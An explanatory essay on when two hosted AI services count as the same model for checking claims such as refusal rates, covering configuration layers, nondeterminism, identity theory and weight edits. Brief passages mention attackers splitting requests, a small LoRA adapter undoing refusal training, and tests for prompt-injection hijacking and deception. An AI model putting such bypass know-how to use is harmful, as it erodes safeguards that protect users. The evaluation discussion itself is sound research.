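# What Counts as the Same AI Model When a Claim Is Checked

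## What lies between a model's name and its answer

A large language model is a program that answers in text. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns input into output. Few users have access to the weights. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep them on their own servers and offer the model under a public name, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers, auditors and regulators use that name when they make claims about the model, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or how often it declines dangerous requests. Someone checking a claim later usually has only the name to go by, and the name refers to a whole service in which the weights are one of many parts. The question of what counts as the same model is therefore how much of that service has to match before a second test bears on the first claim.

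People reach these services through several routes, called surfaces. An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's program send requests and receive answers. In a consumer app, such as ChatGPT or claude.ai, a person types messages and reads the replies. Coding tools and cloud companies that resell access are also surfaces, and the same model name can appear on all of them.

### When a second test gives another figure

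Suppose a team sends a list of 500 requests to a model through its API and the system declines 60 of them, so its refusal rate on that list is 12%. A month later, a second team sends the published list to the same model name and counts 95 refusals, or 19%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the requests in the list. If they are harmless, the figure is an over-refusal rate, and the service has apparently become more frustrating to use. If they are harmful, the service looks more cautious, but the figure still does not measure misuse robustness, which is how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to get harmful help from it. An attacker can reword a request, split it into innocent-looking pieces and keep trying, so a system that declines every bluntly worded request on a list may still help a persistent attacker.

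Four things could explain the gap. The first team may have made a mistake. The two teams may have worked differently, for example by sending different instructions with the list or by disagreeing about whether half an answer is a refusal. The count may have differed by chance. Or the system behind the name may have changed. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss all of these except chance in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). They point out that if a name always led to the same system, a failed replication would be evidence against the original claim or the method. That inference fails if the system can change while its name stays the same.

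The second team can ask for the first team's scripts to narrow down differences in method, and it can repeat its own test to see how much the count varies. It cannot rerun the original test on last month's system unless the provider still serves that system and the name still refers to it. Without that rerun, the second team cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake or the provider changed the system without announcing it.

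Even providers can struggle to trace a change in behavior to its source. In March 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. At first the company found the reports hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Anthropic had access to every component, and a team outside the company has much less access.

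### The path of one request

The configuration is everything that shapes the answer to a request. An outside checker cannot inspect it directly and has to rely on the answers, any data the provider sends with them, and public documentation. In 2026, a request to a hosted model passes through roughly the following stages, though their order differs between services.

Each request comes from an account in a region, and the provider may treat accounts differently. OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that users who state an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, automatically get a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. On the API, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a user's or an entire organization's access to some models after suspicious cybersecurity traffic. Anyone testing a model's robustness to misuse sends this kind of traffic, so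 a test can change how the provider treats the account that runs it. The user chooses the account and sometimes the region, but the provider sets the rules and can apply them at any time. A revocation produces an error code. OpenAI also describes a milder measure, withholding the answer while it runs further checks, which may look like a slow connection.

A router then turns the name into a particular set of weights on a particular machine. Some names fix the weights more firmly than others. A dated snapshot carries a date or version, and the provider says it will keep serving the same model, which in practice means one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at some point in training). An alias carries no date, and the provider may point it to a newer snapshot. The spelling of a name does not reliably show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5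 is an alias on the company's API, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot.

The provider alone chooses which machine runs the model. The choice can differ from one request to the next, and the user does not normally see it. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each of which needs its own optimizations, according to a company postmortem quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). In the same postmortem, which InfoQ (2025) covered, Anthropic attributed a period of degraded answers in August and early September 2025 to three bugs in infrastructure, routing logic and compilation.

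The operator of a product usually places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. On the API, the developer writes the system prompt or leaves it out, and so knows exactly what it contains. In an app, the provider writes it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt for claude.ai and the mobile apps supplies the current date and encourages certain habits, and that the company's periodic updates to it do not apply to the API. Because this prompt includes the date, it changes every day even when nobody edits the wording. Anthropic publishes these app prompts with their history, and Willison (2026) found two dated versions for Haiku 4.5, from October 2025 and January 2026. He also noted that the company does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, another of its products.

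Safeguards against misuse come partly from training and partly from software around the model. Training can teach a model to decline requests in its own words. A safety classifier is a separate automated check that can block requests or answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, classifiers check every request along with everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. A request can therefore be blocked because of text that someone other than the user wrote.

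The provider controls the classifiers and can replace them at any time. Anthropic dates one update of its biology classifier to August 6, 2026 on its own apps and platform, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until they did, the same model name came with different classifiers depending on where the model was used. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier blocks an API request, the API returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", often with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Because this response is not an error and may contain no text, a script that counts errors or searches for apologetic phrases will miss it. OpenAI also runs extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and on the API. According to *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*,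 the product may withhold the content if a check finds no safe way to provide it.

Next, the provider runs the weights on its hardware and through its serving software, a layer the user cannot see directly. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behavior. Serving software can have a much larger effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites measurements in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

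At each step, a model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and sampling settings control how the software picks one. API users can often choose these settings, while an app's provider chooses them for all its users. Many recent models also have an effort setting, which controls roughly how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium on March 4, 2026, and reversed the decision on April 7. Users could see and change the setting, but Anthropic reports that most kept the default.

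When a model needs to search the web or run code, it writes a request for a tool. The harness is the software that supplies the tools, runs the model's actions and returns the results. Developers using the API can build their own harness, but in a finished product the provider supplies it and may update it with any release. One of the Claude Code faults was in the harness. From March 26 to April 10, 2026, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful to users. Tools also bring in material that no one in the chain controls, so the same web search may return different pages a month later.

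Classifiers can act again while the user is receiving the answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how they may stop an answer partway through, leaving the user with a fragment that the company advises developers to discard. Two teams testing the same system might score that fragment differently, one as help given and the other as a refusal.

Some services send a blocked request to a fallback model, usually a less capable one, which may still answer it. The Claude apps do this by default for Fable 5 and 5.1 and show a notice with the name of the model that took over. API customers have to turn fallback on, so the same requests can be refused through the API but answered in the apps. API responses include the name of the model that produced them. Recording it on every turn is useful because, after one fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight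 to the fallback model for about an hour.

### Two senses of "same"

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "same" that people mix together in everyday speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), numerical identity means there is "one thing and not two", and qualitative identity means one thing exactly resembles another. A cup that loses its handle is still numerically the same cup, but it is no longer qualitatively the same as before.

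For hosted models, "the same" can mean one continuing thing or things that are exactly alike, and either can hold without the other. ChatGPT has remained one service through years of updates, though its behavior has changed greatly. Two servers that each hold a copy of one checkpoint hold two separate copies that are exactly alike. Somebody checking a refusal rate needs a model that is like the original, at least in every part of the configuration that could change the rate, and a continuous history under one name doesn't ensure that.

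It also helps to ask "the same what?". The philosopher Peter Geach held that identity is always relative to a kind of thing, so two things can be the same F without being the same G. Most philosophers don't accept this as a theory of identity, but it is a useful way to talk about hosted models. Two requests can reach the same weights but different configurations, so "same model" alone doesn't make clear whether a speaker means the weights or the configuration.

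### Why identical requests get different answers

Some variation remains even when nobody has changed anything. Most of it is deliberate. Services usually draw the next token at random, with odds that depend on the model's scores and on a setting called temperature. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature:

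$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the only two candidates for the first word are "Sure", with a score of 2, and "Sorry", with a score of 1, the answer starts with "Sorry" about 27% of the time at temperature 1 and about 12% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software picks the word with the highest score, so the answer never starts with "Sorry".

In practice, a hosted model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the sums. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, identifies changes in batch size as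 the main reason nearly all hosted models vary at temperature 0. He asked one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 of the 1,000 responses gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With software that kept the order of the sums fixed, all 1,000 responses matched, but the model ran more slowly.

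Fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, does not prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the draws repeatable but does not change the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that reason at length before answering are especially vulnerable, because a tiny early difference can change the whole chain of reasoning.

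Chance is nonetheless the easiest of the four explanations to put a number on. If two teams each send $n$ requests and $p$ is the overall refusal rate, the standard error of the difference between their figures is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\cdot\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 500 requests in each test and an overall refusal rate of 15.5%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points. The gap between 12% and 19% is three times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in roughly one comparison out of 450. When both tests use the same requests, the formula overstates the variation due to chance, because it treats every request as equally likely to be refused, while real systems refuse some nearly always and others almost never. The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent. A routing fault that lasts an afternoon breaks that assumption, and a team that sends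 all 500 requests that afternoon will attribute the fault's effects to the model.

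## What a claim about a model is attached to

The standard error can show that the gap between 12% and 19% is too large to be due to chance, but not whether both teams tested the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis treat this as a problem of reference, the link between a name and the thing it names. On their account, a statement such as "this model refuses 12% of the list" asserts both that somebody tested a configuration that refused 12% and that people who use the model's name later will reach that configuration. A careful experiment supports only the first assertion.

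### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis begin with an identifier, which is whatever a claim uses to pick out a system, such as a model name or a version number. They write $\mathcal{I}$ for the set of identifiers and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of configurations relevant to some class of claims. A resolution is a mapping from identifiers to configurations:

$$r:\mathcal{I}\to\mathcal{S}\cup\{\bot\}$$

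The symbol $\bot$ covers identifiers that lead nowhere. Because a hosted name may lead to different configurations on different occasions, $r(i;c)$ denotes the configuration that identifier $i$ reaches on occasion $c$. Occasions can differ in time, region, user or type of account, and a context $C$ is a collection of them, such as all requests from Europe in March. The identifier is stable over a context if it leads to the same place every time:

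$$\text{stable}(r,i,C)\iff \text{there is one } s \text{ such that } r(i;c)=s \text{ for every } c\in C$$

A claim is bound for use in context $C$ if its identifier is stable over $C$ and $s$ is a real configuration rather than $\bot$. Otherwise it is unbound. The second condition excludes retired models, because a name that returns an error every time is stable but can't be used to test anything.

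Suppose a provider offers a model called nova-chat. On March 2 the name leads to configuration $s_1$, which has weights $W$ and safety classifier $K_1$, and a team measures a refusal rate of 12%. On March 20 the provider replaces $K_1$ with a new classifier, $K_2$, so the name now leads to $s_2$. The team's claim is bound for use from March 2 to March 19, while the name leads to $s_1$, but unbound for use over the whole month. If a second team measures 19% on April 2, it has tested $s_2$, so both figures may be correct. If the provider had installed $K_2$ only in Europe, the claim would have stayed bound for American users. If the provider retires the name in June, the claim is unbound everywhere from then on, regardless of the quality of the original test.

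Ristea and Mavroudis describe three situations in which people depend on a claim being bound. The first is reproduction, as with the two teams and their refusal rates. The second is auditing, where an auditor certifies a model and expects the certificate to hold until something changes. Auditors often test a model before its release, so they need to know that the public gets the system they tested and that it doesn't change afterward. If the model's name can come to refer to a different system, the auditor can either repeat the work on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every use of the model as possibly the use of an uncertified system.

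The remaining situation is equivalence across hosts, which arises when a company relies on a test of the developer's own API but buys the model from a cloud provider. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have them, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what providers disclose after release. A refusal rate measured on one service may therefore be wrong for the other, even when both are tested at the same time. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls this a question of synchronic identity (sameness at one time), as opposed to diachronic identity (sameness over time).

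Researchers and auditors also need different evidence. A researcher usually wants to notice routine updates, and comparing outputs may be enough for that. An auditor has to consider that a provider may have a reason to hide a change and could tune the new configuration to give the old answers on familiar tests. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend cryptographic proof from the provider's hardware for audits.

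### How software identifiers stay fixed

Claims about ordinary software rarely run into this problem, because programmers have built identifiers that keep referring to the same thing. The strongest is a file hash, a short number computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can practically construct another file with the same hash. Other identifiers depend more on people keeping their promise not to reassign them.

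| Identifier | What it leads to | What keeps it stable |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | One exact sequence of bytes | Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash |
| Git commit (a saved state of a software project) | The project's files at that point | Git computes the commit's identifier by hashing its contents |
| Git tag (a label such as "release 2.0") | Whichever commit carries the label | Convention, since people with access can move or delete a tag |
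| Package version | A file in a public registry | The registry's rules on replacing and removing files |
| CVE number (a catalog number for a known security flaw) | A record of the flaw and the affected versions | A public catalog, and the fact that released versions do not change |
| DOI (a permanent identifier for documents and other objects) | The object, even after it moves to another web address | A central registry and the contracts behind it |

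Registry rules can fail, as they did in 2016, when the removal of a small package called left-pad from the npm registry broke thousands of programs that depended on it. In the notation above, an identifier that had led to a file then led to $\bot$. Many programmers now record the hash along with the version number so they notice if the registry sends a different file.

A dated snapshot of a hosted model, like a Git tag, stays fixed as long as its owner leaves it alone. Anyone who doubts a tag can check the commit hash underneath it, but a customer of a closed model usually has no hash to check. A hash of the weights alone would not be enough to confirm that the model is unchanged, because the weights are only one layer of the configuration. Similarly, the same source code can produce different programs when built with different compilers, which is why programmers hash the finished program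 as well as the source.

A hosted model can still be identified exactly. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that runs models for others, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who recorded the hash can later confirm that a deployment is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other six hosts or the nine model developers in their sample.

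### The argument against relying on names

Put in order, the case made by Ristea and Mavroudis runs as follows:

1. A check of a claim has to reach the system that the claim was about.
2. The name of a hosted model leads to a configuration that the service puts together when a request arrives.
3. The provider can change the layers of that configuration without changing the name.
4. So the name does not fix what the original team tested.

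It is well documented that hosted services can change behind a constant name, as when Anthropic staggered an update of its biology classifier in August 2026. Concluding from this that a name does not fix a configuration needs more care. If a provider changes nothing for a year, then by the definition above every claim made under that name stays bound all year, although outsiders cannot know this. The conclusion therefore covers two problems. The configuration behind the name may have changed, or it may have stayed the same without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it. A provider can address the first problem by leaving old versions alone, but the second requires evidence that outsiders can check.

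Abraham and Bucknall looked for such evidence in the public documentation of nine developers and found that none lets an outsider confirm that the system answering API requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI does not specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest, with a report on Claude Opus 4.7 that ties the evaluations to the final released snapshot, but some of the report's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

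Many changes to a configuration seem too small to matter. Nobody would rerun a benchmark because a provider replaced a failed server or corrected a typo in a system prompt. Ristea and Mavroudis do not make clear how to treat such changes. They call a name stable when it always leads to the same configuration and unstable when it leads to "materially different" ones, but they do not define "materially". A name that leads to two trivially different configurations is therefore neither stable nor unstable under their definitions.

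Read literally, the standard would also leave almost every claim unbound. The system prompt on claude.ai includes the date, so any claim about claude.ai would expire when the date changed. On the API, OpenAI's backend labels kept changing under all six model names that Ristea and Mavroudis tracked, including dated snapshots. A standard that nearly every claim fails doesn't help tell good evidence from bad. Their framework is somewhat flexible because people can choose the context over which they need stability, such as a shorter period or a narrower group of users. But that is little use to someone who needs a result to last a year and could easily tolerate a small difference.

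A third objection is to the first premise. Some claims are about a service as people find it, regardless of which models or other components it uses at the time. A consumer group that reports how often a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice wants to know what teenagers receive, so the provider's updates are part of what it is measuring. The product name is the right identifier for such a claim. The claim still needs dates, as an opinion poll does, and a different result three months later would update the report without refuting it.

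Other claims concern a whole class of models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five developers decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. In all 16 test runs, spread over 13 months, the models gave more money to founders from elite universities. By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available for the same test, but the claim that such models favor elite graduates still held. The size of the preference varied between runs, from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations of the amounts invested, so anyone quoting a figure has to name the model and the date.

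The premise holds for claims about the results of a particular configuration, including most benchmark scores and refusal rates. For those claims, the objections about trivial changes and impossible strictness are reasons to use a looser standard of sameness.

### Sameness relative to a claim

Ristea and Mavroudis define $\mathcal{S}$ as the configurations relevant to a class of claims, so what counts as a difference can already depend on the claim. This can be extended into a usable definition, in which two configurations are the same for a claim if they agree on every layer that could affect the claimed result, or if somebody has shown that the remaining differences change the result by less than a stated margin.

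In symbols, let $\varphi$ be the claim, $L_\varphi$ the set of layers that could affect its result, $s_k$ the state of layer $k$ in configuration $s$, $m_\varphi(s)$ the average result of testing $s$ many times, and $\delta$ the margin. Then $s$ and $s'$ are the same for $\varphi$ if

$$s_k=s'_k \text{ for every } k\in L_\varphi \qquad\text{or}\qquad \left|m_\varphi(s)-m_\varphi(s')\right|<\delta,$$

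where the inequality has to rest on evidence. The margin comes from the use of the claim. If a hospital accepts a model as long as it refuses no more than 15% of harmless medical questions, and the measured rate is 12%, a rise of less than 3 points changes nothing for the hospital.

A test that finds no significant difference has not necessarily shown that the difference is small. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 500 requests in March and 65 of 500 in April. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 2.1, so it is not statistically significant. The 90% confidence interval, the usual choice for this purpose, runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 4.4. The whole interval is within 5 points, so the two configurations count as the same at that margin. At the hospital's margin of 3 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends beyond it. With the same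 observed difference, each test would have needed about 1,500 requests to show that the configurations were the same at the hospital's margin.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats null results in this way, with a margin of 5 percentage points. If the interval extends past the margin, the conclusion is only that the test detected nothing. The choice of margin can change the conclusion. Facchini tested one dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 twice, a year apart, for nine effects of a founder's background on the investment. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, five of the nine effects counted as unchanged. With a margin of 0.1, none did, partly because the sample was too small to show that some of them stayed within such a narrow margin. Facchini did not fix these margins before collecting the data, and anyone free to choose a margin afterwards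 could have reported either result.

Two configurations can count as the same model for one claim but not for another. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put the same questions about moral dilemmas to GPT-5.6-Luna twice, 3 to 14 days apart. Only 86% of the individual answers matched, though some mismatch is expected from random sampling. The model's average stance, on a scale from −1 to 1, moved by less than 0.001 (95% interval −0.024 to 0.026). A published average could therefore still be used with a margin of 0.05, but a published answer to one particular question might not recur.

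This definition resembles Geach's idea that things can be the same F without being the same G, so it faces the same main objection. Under Leibniz's Law, identical things cannot differ in any respect. Critics conclude that a relation that allows differences is mere similarity, even if people use the word "same" for it. A checker can accept this, because the checker only needs a relation that preserves one particular property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives an example from arithmetic. The numbers 2 and 11 leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so either can replace the other in any sum or product where only that remainder matters, but not when the question is whether a number is even.

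Every later version of a model has to be within the margin of the configuration that the first team tested, because small changes can add up. Suppose a provider makes five updates, each of which raises the refusal rate by 2 points. If somebody compares each version only with the one before, every comparison passes at a margin of 3 points, while the rate climbs from 12% to 22%. Philosophers know this problem from the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank until nothing original is left. One solution in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to judge sameness relative to a fixed original instead of adding up small steps.

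### Four test cases

A service can change the classifier around a model while keeping the same weights. For a claim about how often the service refuses biology questions, the old and new configurations count as different until somebody measures the effect. For a score on a set of algebra problems, they may well count as the same. If neither classifier blocks any of the problems, the same weights answer all of them, and a tester can confirm this from the stop reasons that the API returns. The new classifier doesn't affect claims about what the weights would do without any classifier. Those claims are about the weights alone, and they are the only kind for which having the same weights is enough.

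**New weights with identical outputs.** If a provider retrains a model and the new weights respond to every possible request exactly as the old ones did, any claim about the model's answers carries over. Claims about its internals, such as which signals precede a lie, do not carry over, and neither do predictions of how it would change with further training. In practice nobody can try every request, so testers only see agreement under the conditions they chose, and that agreement may not hold under others. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a model retrained on data that was 75% harmful stayed within 3 percentage points of its harmless counterpart on a measure of self-interest when both reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same retrained weights scored 30 points lower.

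When only the hardware changes, rounding can change too, so a claim that the model produces one exact text at temperature 0 may fail. Averages over many requests usually change much less. In the same work on disposition drift, server instances differed by up to about 3 points, which is within a 5-point margin but outside a 2-point one. The effects of hardware are not always minor, though, as Anthropic's 2025 compilation bug showed.

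A provider may reverse an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after one made GPT-4o too agreeable. If the provider restores every layer, the configuration is the same as before for any claim. Results from before the update then apply again, even though the name referred to a different configuration in the meantime. The name no longer refers to the configuration that produced results while the update was live. Outsiders have to take the provider's word that the reversal was complete, unless they repeat an earlier test.

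### Who decides which differences matter

The definition depends on which layers could affect a result, and often nobody knows that beforehand. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an experiment in which versions of Claude rated papers submitted for peer review. Replacing Claude Code's long system prompt with a single line lowered the share of papers that Opus 4.6 accepted to 57%, but changed none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. A tester who generalized from either model would have been wrong about the other, and generalizing from Opus 5.5 would have been more dangerous because it would have meant ignoring a layer that can affect results. It is safest to treat every layer as relevant until somebody has tested it. Outsiders cannot see whether the layers of hosted models match, so they will almost always have to establish sameness by measurement.

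If a checker has to measure the refusal rate again to show that two configurations are the same for a claim about refusal rates, the verdict of sameness adds nothing to the new measurement. When a test is easy to repeat, the checker can just run it again. The definition is more useful when the original test took a lot of work, for example when specialists spent weeks trying to get the model to help with a weapon. A few hundred automated requests might then show whether the system has changed enough to justify repeating that work. But this assumes that any change that would affect the specialists' result would also show up in the automated one, and somebody has to establish that separately for each kind of claim.

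Someone also has to judge whether a change is material. Only the provider sees most changes, and it has an interest in calling them immaterial when the existing results are flattering. Abraham and Bucknall note that rules on AI often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining a threshold. They propose three triggers. A large shift in capability or refusals on a fixed set of tests would require a new evaluation, and a measurable drift in behavior would require new documentation. The provider would also have to log any change to a component such as a system prompt, classifier or router within a set time, whatever its effect. The log is the most useful of these against a self-serving provider, because it lets whoever relies on the claim decide whether a change matters. The tests are easier to get around. Abraham and Bucknall concede that somebody has to choose the thresholds,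 and that a provider may keep its results steady on the known tests while the model drifts elsewhere. Secret or rotating tests would reduce that risk but not remove it.

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) argues that whether a system remains the same depends on its function and on the norms of the society that uses it. In principle, then, the decision isn't the developer's, and a hospital and a games company could reasonably disagree about the same update. This seems right about who is entitled to judge, but it gives no numerical criterion. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) more practically recommends that a claim state the versions of the service and the test, the conditions it covers, and the changes that call for a new assessment.

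It matters that these things are stated when the claim is made, because the provider's incentives depend on the result. A provider with a good safety score benefits from a wide margin, because the score then still applies after many updates. If the result is embarrassing, the provider benefits from a narrow margin, because after any small change it can say that the finding concerned an older system. Publishing the margin with the result, before anyone knows what the next update will bring, prevents the provider from later choosing whichever margin suits it.

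## The same weights

If everyone agreed that a model is simply its weights, there would be little to argue about. Two systems would be the same model exactly when they used the same weights in the same network, regardless of the rest of the configuration. $L_\varphi$, the set of layers that could affect a claimed result, would contain only the weights, whatever the claim $\varphi$.

There is a good case for identifying a model by its weights, because they hold nearly everything it learned in training. A system prompt can tell a weak model to write a proof, but it cannot supply the ability. Developers also tend to expect learned tendencies, such as deceiving users or admitting mistakes, to carry over wherever the same weights are used. Anthropic's alignment assessments, which test for such tendencies, mostly examine the bare model rather than the products built around it.

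Anyone who holds two weights files can compare their hashes without running any tests. Matching hashes show that the weights are identical. Identical weights can still have different hashes, because saving the same numbers in another file format changes the hash.

The view fits theft especially well. Somebody who stole the weights would get the model's abilities without the provider's classifiers, so a test of the weights alone is the right test of that danger. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company estimates that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

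### One set of weights, two names

Fable and Mythos are the clearest test of the view, because Anthropic sells one set of weights under both names. It released version 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as its fallback. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted organizations. Anthropic repeated the arrangement with version 5.1 in September and released a 5.2 pair in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 states that the two configurations share "identical model weights."

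Anthropic chose which configuration to run for each test of version 5. It used Mythos to learn what the weights can do and Fable to learn what the public gets, though some tests used neither.

| Question | What the testers ran |
|---|---|
| How well can the model attack software? | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Can it help people make known biological weapons? | An earlier version trained not to refuse |
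| Can it do the biology needed for new ones? (automated tests) | The final Mythos 5 |
| Does it deceive users or act against their wishes? | Mythos 5 without Fable's added safeguards |
| Can hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack it? | Mythos 5 |
| Can people misuse the public product? | Fable 5 with classifiers and fallback |
| How well does it code and do office work? | Mythos 5, Fable 5 or both, depending on the benchmark |

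The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested checkpoints from before the release, so its findings on cyberattacks and on sabotage of safety research concern weights that may differ somewhat from the ones Anthropic released.

Several conclusions about Fable rest on tests of Mythos. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behavior, about as much as Opus 4.8, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. The card also extends the hijacking results to Fable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to testing resistance to hijacking on Mythos alone, since users will meet Fable with its safeguards on. He also wanted a direct comparison of the two on alignment, to see whether the name, or the model's awareness that classifiers might be monitoring it, makes a difference.

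On June 11, two days after the release, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures for three benchmarks: FrontierCode and CursorBench, which test programming, and AutomationBench. Mythos and Fable have the same weights, but the correction mattered because Fable's scores include the effect of its safeguards. The original labels attributed those scores to the weights without safeguards. Somebody with access to Mythos who reran FrontierCode might have got a higher score and wrongly concluded that Anthropic's test was faulty.

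Anthropic had made a different kind of mix-up two months earlier. The changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records the removal of a quotation that the company had attributed to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. The weights view explains this error, because the two models have different weights, but it does not explain the one involving the Fable figures.

Anthropic has used both names for the same configuration, and the name Mythos for more than one. Its launch post described the model planned for biology researchers both as Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards and as Mythos 5 with those safeguards lifted. Cyber safeguards stay on for these researchers but are off for the security organizations that also use "Mythos 5". The introduction to the 5.1 card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but one audit in the same card ran it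 with every classifier except the cyber ones. A claim about Mythos therefore has to list the safeguards that were active.

### When the weights are almost the same

Fable and Mythos are an easy case for the weights view in one respect, because nobody disputes that their weights match. But engineers can alter a model in several ways that make it unclear whether its weights are still the same.

**Quantization** means storing each weight less precisely to save memory. In a simple scheme, software divides a weight $w$ by a step size $s$, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies it by $s$ again when the model runs:

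$$\hat{w}=s\cdot\text{round}(w/s)$$

A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, they might run from −0.8 to 0.7, and weights of 0.187 and 0.234 would both become 0.2. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 35 at 4 bits, so it needs fewer chips.

Quantization changes nearly every weight, so on a strict reading the quantized copy is a new model. But the rounding errors partly cancel, and a well-made copy often behaves much like the original. Anyone who accepts the copy as the same model is relying on that similarity, which has to be measured and can vary by task. A provider that promises fixed weights should therefore say whether switching to a lower-precision copy would break the promise. Statistical tests on the model's answers can sometimes detect the switch.

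**Adapters** leave every original number alone and add a few new ones. In a widely used design called LoRA, engineers freeze a large table of weights $W$ and train two thin tables, $A$ and $B$. For an input $x$, the layer then computes

$$(W+BA)\,x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, meaning that $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, adds 65,536 more, or 0.4%. An addition this small can still change a model's behavior a good deal, for instance by undoing its training to refuse. Counting changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much behavior has changed. A quantized copy may behave more like the original than a model with an adapter does, even though quantization alters almost every weight and the adapter alters none.

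Whether the weights count as changed under a hash check depends on where engineers store the adapter's numbers. They can add $BA$ to $W$ and save the result as a new file with a new hash, or they can keep $BA$ in a separate file and apply it as the model runs, which leaves the original file and its hash unchanged. The two methods give the same answers, apart from rounding.

**Steering vectors** raise the same problem without any further training of the model. As a network processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers look for a direction in these activations that goes with some concept, then push the activations along it while the model runs. If a layer would normally produce $Wx+b$, where $b$ is a fixed list of learned numbers, steering it with a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ gives

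$$(Wx+b)+\alpha v = Wx+(b+\alpha v)$$

Steering every input this way is therefore equivalent to editing $b$, which is part of the weights. The file on disk remains untouched.

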